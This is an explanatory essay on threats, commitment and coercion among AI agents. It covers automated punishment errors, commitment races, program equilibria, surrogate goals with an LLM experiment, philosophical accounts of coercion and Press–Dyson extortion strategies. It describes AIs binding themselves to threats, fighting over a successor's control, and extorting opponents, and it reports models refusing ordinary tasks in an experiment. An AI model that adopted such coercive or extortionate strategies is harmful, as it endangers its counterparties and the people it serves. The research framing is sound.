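*q* > 1 − *a*(1 − *e*) / *b*.

With *a* = 9 and *b* = 19, a second player who never punishes sharers by mistake must punish 53% of grabs to deter them. If the second player wrongly punishes one sharer in ten, that threshold rises only to 57%. A machine that punishes nearly every grab easily exceeds this, so it can deter people even if it wrongly punishes many sharers.

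Commitment also remains attractive to the second player. If *d* is the chance that the threat deters, a commitment is now worth 11 × *d* × (1 − *e*), compared with 1 for making no commitment. At an error rate *e* of one in ten, *d* has to exceed about 10%, up from 9%. But this assumes that the worst result of a mistake is a lost deal. Suppose a threat gains its maker 10 each time it works and misfires once in a thousand times. The threat is worth making only if a misfire does less than about 10,000 in damage. Cancelling a contract by mistake might do less damage than that, but starting a nuclear war would do more.

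Small error rates also add up over many interactions. If the chance of a wrongful punishment is one in a thousand each time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* interactions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of punishing wrongly in each interaction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful punishment is about 10% over a hundred interactions and 63% over a thousand. To keep it below 5% over a thousand interactions, the error rate would have to be about one in 20,000. A purchasing agent that deals with thousands of suppliers will almost certainly punish at least one of them wrongly unless its error rate is far below one in 1,000.

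Software errors are often not independent, because many copies of a program can share the same fault. One faulty clock could mark every delivery as late on the same day. Even if this caused no more wrongful punishments on average than independent errors would, the company could lose all its suppliers at once. A program can also act before anyone notices the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems helped wipe out a huge amount of stock-market value within minutes. Outsiders may also cause errors deliberately. A rival supplier could gain by falsifying the delivery record, and a hostile group could try to start a war by feeding false signals to a launch system.

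Wrongful punishments also make up a larger share of all punishments when a threat works well. Suppose a program catches every late delivery but also wrongly marks 1% of punctual ones as late. These are the results for 1,000 deliveries:

| Deliveries that are really late | Rightful punishments | Wrongful punishments | Share that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
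| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

When nearly everyone complies, violations are so rare that even a very accurate detection system will produce mostly false alarms. The same is true of warnings of nuclear attack. Removing a person's chance to reconsider therefore does the most harm when deterrence is succeeding.

In the deterrence game, the threat can still work with that person in place. Suppose a program punishes every grab and wrongly punishes 10% of sharers. A reviewer then cancels 90% of the wrongful punishments but also, out of leniency or error, 30% of the rightful ones. The program now wrongly punishes only 1% of sharers and still punishes 70% of grabs, well above the 53% needed for deterrence at that error rate. However, a supplier that knows about the reviewer can plead with them after a late delivery, and the threat will no longer deter a supplier that expects to succeed more than about half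 the time.

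## What happens when both sides can commit?

A supplier can automate its threats as easily as its customer can. Suppose the customer's program will cancel the contract unless the supplier cuts its price by 10%, and the supplier's program will stop deliveries unless the customer pays 10% more. Either commitment might have worked against a partner that was free to give way, but together they end a contract that both sides wanted to keep.

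Schelling recognized this danger in 1956. Economists including Crawford (1982) and Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) later modeled it formally, as Chlaß and Miettinen recount in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025). A simple example based on the same idea shows why two sensible agents might both take the risk.

### Dividing 10 when both may bind themselves

Two agents have 10 units of money to divide. Each can try to bind itself to demanding 7, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the other. An attempt might fail, for instance, because the principal can still override the agent. If only one attempt succeeds, the other agent takes the remaining 3. If neither succeeds, they split the money 5–5. If both succeed, the demands add up to 14 and both agents get nothing.

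When both try, each can expect

7*s*(1 − *s*) + 3*s*(1 − *s*) + 5(1 − *s*)² = 5(1 − *s*²).

An agent that holds back while the other tries gets 3 with probability *s* and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 2*s*. Trying is therefore better when 5*s*² is less than 2*s*, or when *s* is below 0.4. If the other agent holds back, trying is worth 5 + 2*s* and holding back is worth 5, so trying is always better. Below 0.4, then, trying is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the other agent does. These are an agent's average winnings when *s* is 0.3:

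| | Other agent holds back | Other agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tries | 5.6 | 4.55 |

Both agents try to commit, each ends up with 4.55 on average, and 9% of the talks collapse. Each would have had 5 if neither had tried to commit, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

When *s* is above 0.4, each agent wants to try only if the other is unlikely to. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One agent may commit while the other gives way, but the game doesn't determine which. If the agents are in the same position and neither can predict the other, the equilibrium is for each to try with probability 0.4/*s*. Each then becomes bound 40% of the time, so both are bound and talks collapse 16% of the time, however reliable the attempts are.

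Larger demands make the problem worse. For a demand of *D*, trying to commit is dominant whenever *s* is below (*D* − 5)/5. That limit is 0.8 for a demand of 9. It rises to 1 for a demand of the whole 10, because an agent that doesn't try gets nothing anyway if the other's commitment succeeds. If attempts to claim everything succeed 90% of the time, both agents will still try, and 81% of talks will collapse.

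Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds a similar tendency towards extreme demands. In a single round of Pei's model, players who commit always demand the whole amount. Repetition can change this. Suppose that whenever neither side commits, they divide the money as they did in the last round without conflict. An unequal deal can then carry over into later rounds. Pei shows that when players are patient and committing costs little, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every round.

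It also matters whether the parties can still back down. Chlaß and Miettinen note that in models where backing down is a choice, and both sides know exactly what each would lose by it, the parties reach an efficient agreement. Commitment then affects only who gets more. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, by Dutta, presents a model in which bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. The danger is greatest when commitments are irrevocable and each side makes its own without knowing about the other's. Automation can easily produce both conditions.

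People handle irrevocable commitments better than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros in an ultimatum game, where the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. In one version, the responder could commit to a minimum share. In another, both players could commit at the same time. The commitments always succeeded and were visible before the proposer made an offer.

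A responder who cared only about money should have committed to 10 euros, which would have left the proposer no worse off than without a deal. Responders instead committed to roughly half, and stayed closer to half when proposers could commit too. Proposers also committed to half, although they had nothing to gain by committing. In the later rounds, players lost almost no money in either version, but rejections remained a significant problem in the ordinary ultimatum game. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results.

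An equal split is an obvious target when people divide a single sum of money, but a supply contract covers prices, delivery dates and liability, and has no obvious midpoint. AI agents also might not share people's sense of fairness.

### Commitment races

In the example with 10, both agents try to commit at the same time. If one could commit first and show the other that it had, it would get 7, so each has a reason to go first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead advanced AI systems to commit too early, with disastrous results.

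The argument concerns consequentialists in the narrow sense of agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care whether someone created their present options by bullying them. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. A consequentialist that meets an agent already bound to demanding 7 will take 3, because 3 is more than nothing. If it expects others to reason the same way, it will also bind itself to demanding 7 whenever it can do so first.

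Reputation usually limits this. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect to lose it again, so even a consequentialist may refuse. That restraint weakens when the stakes are very high or the agent expects few later encounters.

Whether an agent commits first depends on how much it knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, rather than on clock time. Knowing about them tempts it to adapt, so it can gain by committing before it has learnt much about the other side, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. All the agents would be better off if they all waited and learnt more, but each does better by committing early.

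Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. Both solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal, but they can divide the same resource quite differently. Suppose two agents divide 10 units of computing time, and the first can use all 10 while the second can use only 5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives 5 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That fraction is two thirds here, so the first gets 6.67 units and the second 3.33. If each agent insists on the definition that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67 units, more than the 10 available.

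Harmful threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might do worse because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, their commitments might be easier to believe, and some systems might be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo presents these as strong claims weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is big.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, gives a more practical example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in 60% before either finds out. They could try to avoid this by making each demand lapse if the other side has made an incompatible one. But an agent known to drop its demand this way invites the other to demand more, so each may prefer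 a commitment with no exceptions.

### Would better decision theory end the race?

Some writers think that sufficiently rational agents would not race to commit first. Samin, in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, argues that an agent need not treat a demand differently because the other side has already committed to it. The agent can respond as it would have planned to before it learnt about the commitment. If others know that its response will make such commitments unprofitable, they have no reason to make them. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would reason similarly, because it chooses its policy in advance.

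DiGiovanni accepts in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updatelessness may prevent careless commitments. An agent that had overlooked some other fair solution could act as though it had considered that solution from the beginning. But an updateless agent also avoids letting its demand depend on the other side's demand, since that would weaken its position. When both agents do this, they are back to choosing simultaneously, without knowing what the other will do.

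In the example with 10, suppose commitments always succeed. An agent does better by binding itself to 7 if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the other will do the same. If both agents put that chance at 30%, both bind themselves and get nothing, because each misjudged the other even though it calculated correctly.

One possible answer is that very capable agents would reason so similarly that each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. An agent inclined to demand 7 would realize that the other was about to demand 7 too. DiGiovanni doubts that agents will be this similar. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or start from different expectations. It is also unclear that competition would leave only one way of bargaining, because the best way depends on whom an agent bargains with, and different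 agents will have met different opponents.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. Samin has a good case that threatening an agent known to resist is unprofitable, but that doesn't show that the threatener will know the target resists, or that it will let its policy depend on the target's. The threatener could refuse to do so, just as the target does.

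### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike people, software agents can make their choices depend directly on each other's code. In a program equilibrium, each principal submits a program that can read the others, and no principal could do better by submitting a different program.

DiGiovanni describes a classic program of this kind, which McAfee devised for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, both programs cooperate. If one principal instead submits a program that always defects, the codes don't match, so the other program defects too, and the principal who switched ends up worse off. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the two never meet again, and neither principal needs an unusual decision theory to see why.

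A program that cooperates only with identical code would defect against a harmless copy with one extra space. More flexible versions try to prove that the other program will cooperate, or simulate it. All of them require agents to reveal how they make decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this may be impractical and that agents' commitments may be incompatible. It is also difficult to verify that an agent is actually running the code it revealed.

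The method also supports bad outcomes. Suppose two programs divide 10 and get nothing if their demands total more than 10. When they face each other, the first demands 7 and the second demands 3. Against any other program, each demands all 10. Neither principal can gain by changing its program, because the other program would then demand all 10 and leave it with nothing. So 7–3 is an equilibrium, and the same construction works for 9–1 and 5–5. Two programs that always demand all 10 are also in equilibrium, although both get nothing, because neither principal could get anything by changing its program alone.

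Results of this kind, called folk theorems, broadly show that conditional commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. This helps both sides in the prisoner's dilemma, because they both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to secure it. In a bargaining problem, many deals are possible and each side prefers a different one. Reading each other's code can make any of those deals stable, but it gives the agents no way to choose among them, so each still has a reason to commit first to the deal it prefers.

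### Refusing every threat

The target of a threat can also adopt a policy in advance. The simplest policy is never to give in, as Parfit's threat-ignorer does on the desert island. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the main argument for refusing, which is that giving in to one extortionist encourages others. Ordinary bargaining doesn't have this effect, because paying someone a good price gives nobody a reason to harm you.

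If others know about the policy and believe it, threats against the agent become pointless. For example, an agent that commits to demanding 7 gets nothing from a partner who will never accept less than 5. But the policy does not deter agents that committed before they learnt of it or that do not believe it, and each encounter with one of them ends in the worst outcome for both sides.

Flat refusal also requires an agent to tell threats from warnings. When a bank says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage, this is a warning in Schelling's terms, because the bank would do so to recover its money whether or not it expected to influence the owner. An owner who ignores the warning on principle will lose the house.

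### Giving in some of the time

An agent can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. Samin explains a rule that Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game. Suppose the players are dividing 10 and a fair share is 5. If the proposer asks to keep 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to make a fair offer. The responder still gets 4 most of the time, while always refusing such offers would leave it with nothing.

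The responder accepts larger demands less often. If the proposer keeps 9, the probability of acceptance must be below 5/9. One reader of Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice. But under that rule, the responder would accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time, compared with about 83% under Yudkowsky's.

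The same idea applies to threats in general. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and *c* what it loses by carrying out the threat, both compared with what it would get without threatening. The threat doesn't pay if the target gives in with a probability below

*c* / (*g* + *c*).

Samin gives an example based on Chicken, in which each driver gets 2 from a fair arrangement, 5 if only the other driver swerves, and −100 in a crash. The table compares this example with the ultimatum and deterrence games.

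| Situation | Gain if the target gives in | Loss from carrying out the threat | Target gives in less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, proposer keeps 6 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer keeps 9 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Samin's version of Chicken | 3 | 102 | 97% |
| Deterrence game | 10 | 1 | 9% |

When a conflict would be disastrous for the threatener, a small chance of refusal is enough to make threatening unprofitable. A driver who refuses to swerve just that often would crash into a committed opponent about 3% of the time, while one who always refuses would crash every time. When carrying out the threat would do the threatener little harm, the target has to refuse almost every time.

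The rule would also end the contest in the example with 10. Suppose an agent accepts 3 with a probability slightly below 5/7 when the other has successfully committed to 7. Trying to commit is then worse than holding back, whatever the other agent does. If each knows the other follows the rule, both hold back and get 5.

Samin would apply the rule even to a device that makes a fixed demand and cannot respond. If agents treated such devices more gently than other negotiators, people would send devices to negotiate for them. A boulder that nobody pushed is different, because swerving to avoid it doesn't encourage anyone to roll more boulders.

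This policy has the same weakness as the threats it is meant to resist. When the random draw calls for a refusal, the responder gives up 4 and gets nothing in return. An agent that considers only what it can still gain will accept instead, and a proposer that foresees this will keep 6 every time. The responder therefore needs a commitment of its own. It must also make its probabilities known, since a single acceptance doesn't show whether it accepts with probability 83% or 100%.

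### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The 5/6 rule sets how often an agent should refuse an unfair demand, but the agent has to decide for itself which demands are unfair. Two sincere agents with different standards will sometimes refuse each other's honest offers. In the example with computing time, the first agent thinks 6.67 units is its fair share, while the second thinks each should get 5. When the first agent proposes its split, the second accepts slightly less than 75% of the time. When the second proposes an equal split, the first accepts slightly less than 67% of the time, because it thinks the second deserves only 3.33. Between a quarter and a third of their negotiations fail, though neither is trying to exploit the other.

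That is still much better than refusing every time, and Samin regards this as one of the rule's strengths. But in negotiations over many issues, ideas of fairness could differ so much that most offers fail. One reader of the post asked whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness after many rejections. The failures continue if it doesn't, but revising lets others shift its standard by rejecting its fair offers.

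Repeated offers cause another difficulty. Suppose the proposer first asks for 9, which the responder accepts with a probability of about 5/9. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers an equal split, which the responder accepts. The proposer averages about 7.2 overall, more than it would get by offering an equal split at the start. Samin suggests rejecting every opening offer and using the random rule only for the other side's final offer. But the agent may be unable to tell which offer is final. A partner might also improve its offer for a good reason, such as learning that the goods are worth more than it thought.

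Yudkowsky's earlier proposal lets the parties meet partway. Each starts with the deal it considers fair, then allows a series of deals, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side than the one before. In the example DiGiovanni quotes, the first deal is worth 100 to each side, the second is worth 98 to the agent and 99 to the other side, and the third is worth 96 and 98. The two series should eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Because each step also leaves the other side slightly worse off, neither can gain by exaggerating what it considers fair.

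DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to take part. Suppose an AI is confident that its opponent will back down rather than fight. If the AI agrees to the procedure, the opponent no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so the AI may prefer to keep a fight possible. A promise not to demand more would remove this worry, but the opponent would struggle to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

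### Making failed threats less harmful

A different approach keeps the demands the same and reduces the damage when they are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents negotiate that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents make conflict less destructive but keep bargaining as if it were as destructive as before. They don't have to agree on what is fair.

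The example with 10 shows why the last condition matters. Suppose *s* is 0.5, so that each agent tries to commit 80% of the time, 16% of talks collapse and each agent averages 4.2. The agents now arrange for a collapse to leave each with 2 instead of nothing. If they behave as before, their average rises to 4.52. But a milder collapse also makes trying to commit more attractive. If they respond to this, trying becomes the dominant strategy, 25% of talks collapse and the average is only 4.25. The agents lose most of the benefit because they take more risks, just as insured drivers may become less careful.

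One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company's agent gives up a contract. The company can give its agent the goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, which the agent must care about exactly as much as preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same expense and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns it, the company suffers no damage.

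The threatener loses nothing under this arrangement, so it has no reason to resist it, whereas it would resist a policy of flat refusal. But it also has no strong reason to switch to the harmless threat, since both threats work equally well. The company could fix that by making its agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. The arrangement also works only if the rival believes that the agent cares about burnt money. And it doesn't discourage threats, because the agent gives in as often as before.

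Another kind uses programs that renegotiate after a failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and if they fail to agree, both will try to seize control and one will set off a doomsday device. Each can instead submit a program that makes the same demand, but if the talks fail and both programs are of this type, the AIs will fight without the device. They still fight, but the result is less bad for both.

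Agents might still decline such offers because they prefer different improvements, or because they suspect that the other side has raised its demands knowing that conflict will be milder. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but that these rest on assumptions it wants to relax or understand better. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, an AI that must never change its values without human approval could not adopt one during a crisis if it could not reach anyone.

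### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

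Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples, taught the model to respond to the surrogate threat as it had responded to the ordinary one.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation.
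- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model with special training for the translation.

Each step of the procedure took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision was shown only an ordinary threat and was never told that the real one was harmless. A model told that nobody will get hurt may be less likely to give in, which would make the surrogate goal fail.

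Fine-tuning matched the model's responses most closely, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The simple prompt did much worse and also changed how models responded to ordinary threats. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats under the three-step procedure, so results for that combination cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

An agent with a surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios to test for this. The three-step procedure changed behaviour by about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5% when the model could reason in writing before answering, and by more than 10% when it could not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt also lowered some scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with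 it, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because it had the smallest side effects.

The experiment used old models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, in April 2024. Current models follow complicated instructions much better, so a simple prompt might now be enough. They may also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless, which could make them harder to convince.

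The default behaviour was also partly artificial. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the responses varied enough to test. The models could only give in or refuse, and no second agent chose which threat to make. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make an agent treat two threats alike. It didn't test whether real opponents would notice the surrogate goal, believe it and switch to the harmless threat, and the goal protects the agent's principal only if they do.

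## When does enforcing a commitment become coercion?

Agents need to recognize unfair demands and threats, whether they are resisting someone else's or making their own. Suppose one purchasing agent threatens to cancel a supplier's contract if the next delivery is late, and another threatens to ruin a supplier's business unless the supplier lowers its price. Both agents threaten a harm that they hope never to inflict. Most people would call the first threat enforcement and the second extortion, but it is hard to explain why.

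Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The label matters partly because coercion makes consent invalid. If the second supplier agrees to the lower price, it may not be bound by that agreement.

### Nozick's account and the baseline

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which one party coerces another if and only if:

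- it aims to keep the other from doing something;
- it communicates a claim to the other;
- the claim is that if the other does this thing, it will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable than not doing it;
- the other finds the claim credible;
- the other does not do the thing;
- part of the other's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

On this account, only threats that work are coercive, so an agent carries out a threat only after an attempt at coercion has failed, although doing so may help coerce the next target. Some later writers prefer to judge the attempt, since whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood. Judging the attempt suits developers better because they have to decide how an agent will behave before they know how anyone will respond.

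The conditions also seem to cover ordinary trade. A travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay makes it less attractive for customers to keep their money. Nozick therefore separates threats from offers using a baseline, which he describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the baseline. A robber is making a threat, because people normally keep their valuables without being hurt. Someone who refuses the travel agent's proposal keeps their money and gets no holiday, which is what would normally happen anyway, so the proposal is an offer.

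But "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, yet the slave is plainly acting under threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the target prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

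Michael Gorr objects that if the target's preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. Since most people would prefer free electricity, an electricity company would then be coercing its customers when it cuts off those who refuse to pay, which it isn't. Harry Frankfurt raises a different objection. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, illustrates it with a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer.

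Nozick's rule also gives an odd result for the purchasing agent. Suppose the contract allows cancellation for lateness, but the company has always overlooked late deliveries. The supplier prefers what usually happens to what the contract allows, so by Nozick's rule the company would be making a coercive threat if it announced that it would start enforcing the contract.

### Wertheimer's moralised version

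Alan Wertheimer avoids this result by always using a moral baseline. In his 1987 book on coercion, a proposal is coercive if it passes two tests. The proposer must threaten to make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which usually means violating the target's rights. The target must also have no reasonable choice except to give in. A wrongful but trivial threat is not coercive because it fails the second test.

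The table applies the two baselines to variations on the opening cases. In all of them, the contract allows cancellation for lateness, and losing this customer would ruin the supplier. The entries show how the supplier would fare if the buyer did what it announced.

| What the buyer announces | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what the supplier is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| It will cancel after a late delivery, as it always has | No worse off | No worse off |
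| It will cancel after a late delivery, though it has always overlooked them | Worse off | No worse off |
| It will spread false complaints unless the price falls, which it has never done before | Worse off | Worse off |
| It will spread false complaints unless the price falls, as it does to every supplier | No worse off | Worse off |
| It will not renew the contract unless the price falls, though it has always renewed | Worse off | No worse off |

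The moral baseline gives the more plausible answer in the second and fourth rows. The last row is harder because the buyer threatens the supplier with ruin to get a lower price, but nobody owes the supplier another contract, so on Wertheimer's account this is only hard bargaining.

Some philosophers would disagree if the buyer had caused the supplier's dependence. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute islander whose only possible employer offers a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat. He argues that the offer is coercive because it should be compared with how the worker would fare without this interference. Similarly, a buyer might have insisted for years that the supplier sell to nobody else. Joan McGregor goes further, arguing that a much stronger party can coerce a dependent one by exploiting its position, whether or not it created the dependence.

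Wertheimer's approach also makes it difficult to describe justified coercion. Most people think the state coerces would-be thieves by threatening them with prison, and that it is right to. But if a thief has no right to escape punishment, the threat isn't coercive on Wertheimer's approach, because it wouldn't make the thief worse off than they ought to be. Other critics point out that people can often recognize coercion before they know whether it is justified.

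For AI agents, the main practical difficulty may be that finding the baseline requires knowing what each side is entitled to. A court might decide that years of overlooked late deliveries had changed the supplier's rights. An agent that judged its own threats by Wertheimer's standard would have to predict such decisions, and its principal would benefit if it interpreted the contract in the principal's favor.

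### Tests that avoid a full theory of rights

An agent would be easier to design around a simpler test, such as whether the target agreed to the rule in advance. Craig Carr gives the example of a coach who tells a player to follow the game plan or leave the field. The threat hardly reduces the player's freedom, because it is part of an arrangement that makes team sport possible. A cancellation clause works in much the same way, and the supplier can bargain over the penalty before it applies.

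But agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify enforcement. We can justly punish thieves even though they never agreed to the law against theft, while Zimmerman's island worker might sign any contract, however unfair. Asking whether an agent agreed also helps little when agents leave breaches out of their contracts, as Sajja and Zimmermann's models did by default.

Another possible test is whether the threatener has a right to do what it threatens. Mitchell Berman argues that it is wrong to threaten an act if, and only if, the act itself would be wrong. This explains why a buyer may threaten to cancel after a breach but not to spread lies. Blackmail is the standard counterexample, because someone may have a right to reveal an affair, or to keep quiet about it, and still do wrong by demanding money for silence. Nuclear deterrence may be a counterexample in the other direction,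 if Kavka is right that a nation can justifiably threaten retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out.

Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* also considers bluffs. A bluffer doesn't intend to carry out the threat, but a believable bluff still seems worse than a false warning about a danger from another source. The wrongness of the threatened act alone doesn't easily explain this difference.

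Stephen White suggests that threats can be wrong because they make the target responsible for preventing something that should not be the target's responsibility. This helps with a case that Berman's test gets wrong. Suppose a supplier delivers late, and the buyer offers not to cancel in exchange for a discount. That looks like an ordinary settlement. But if the buyer instead asks the supplier to withdraw a complaint to a regulator, it uses the same right to cancel to control something that has nothing to do with the delivery.

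Proportionality also matters, but it is more useful for limiting enforcement than for identifying extortion. An extortionist can make a modest demand, such as $1,000 to avoid $1,500 of damage, while a legitimate enforcer may need a harsh penalty. Suppose a late delivery harms the buyer by $3,000 and saves the supplier $2,000, and the buyer can prove lateness only half the time. The penalty must exceed $4,000 to deter a supplier that cares only about average profit, so an agent limited to recovering the buyer's $3,000 loss could not deter it.

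A test based on profit has to specify which gains count, because both purchasing agents gain if the supplier complies. One gets the punctual delivery it was already promised, while the other gets a discount it had no claim to, so the test again depends on the baseline.

It is easier to check whether an enforcer profits when its target defies it. A buyer that charges a late fee larger than its loss profits from late deliveries, so it might set impossible deadlines or delay the unloading to collect the fee. But a robber usually gains nothing from shooting a victim who resists, so this test can detect abusive enforcement and still miss plain extortion.

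The last candidate is whether the threatener would accept the same rule against itself. A company that cancels orders over late deliveries, for example, would have to accept its suppliers cancelling over late payments. This is close to Kant's view that coercion is justified when it prevents someone from interfering with the equal freedom of others. The test works badly for unequal roles, since a coach can bench a player without accepting that players may bench the coach. A rich company could also pass the test by accepting a rule that lets either side start a price war, knowing that only its poorer supplier could be ruined. To prevent this, the company would have to judge the rule as if it had the supplier's finances.

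### Extortion without a spoken threat

All these tests assume an announced rule, but a threatener may not need to announce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mafias and oppressive governments, which can control large populations with few open threats because people remember what happened to others. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which applies Nozick's ideas to AI systems, likewise distinguishes explicit threats from implicit ones.

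In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can extort the other through moves alone. They use the standard payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Their extortioner cooperates with a probability set only by the outcome of the previous round.

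In the worked example, the extortioner wants its surplus, meaning its average score above 1, to be three times the opponent's. The table shows how the strategy achieves this. The fourth column is the extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's. The extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round is that number divided by 26, plus 1 if it has just cooperated.

| Last round: extortioner, opponent | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Difference | Extortioner's next chance of cooperating |
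|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Defected, defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so its changes must average zero over a long game. The differences in the fourth column must therefore also average zero, which means the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does and however much of the game it remembers.

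The opponent can still choose how large both surpluses are:

| Opponent cooperates | Extortioner's average score | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that only tries to raise its own score will end up cooperating every time, although it gets 1.91 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson remark that the extortioner can then leave its strategy running unattended. An opponent that realizes the extortioner might change its strategy is in an ultimatum game, and can refuse to cooperate until it gets a better deal.

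The same method can produce a fair strategy if the player asks for a surplus equal to the opponent's. One version is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Pairing a strategy with itself tests whether a player could accept its own rule. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating get 3 each. Two extortioners who each demand three times the other's surplus can both get it only if both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting and get 1 each.

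### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested such strategies on 60 students in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what their opponent was. Half faced an extortionate program, and half faced a generous one that also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to earn more than its opponent. Against either program, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

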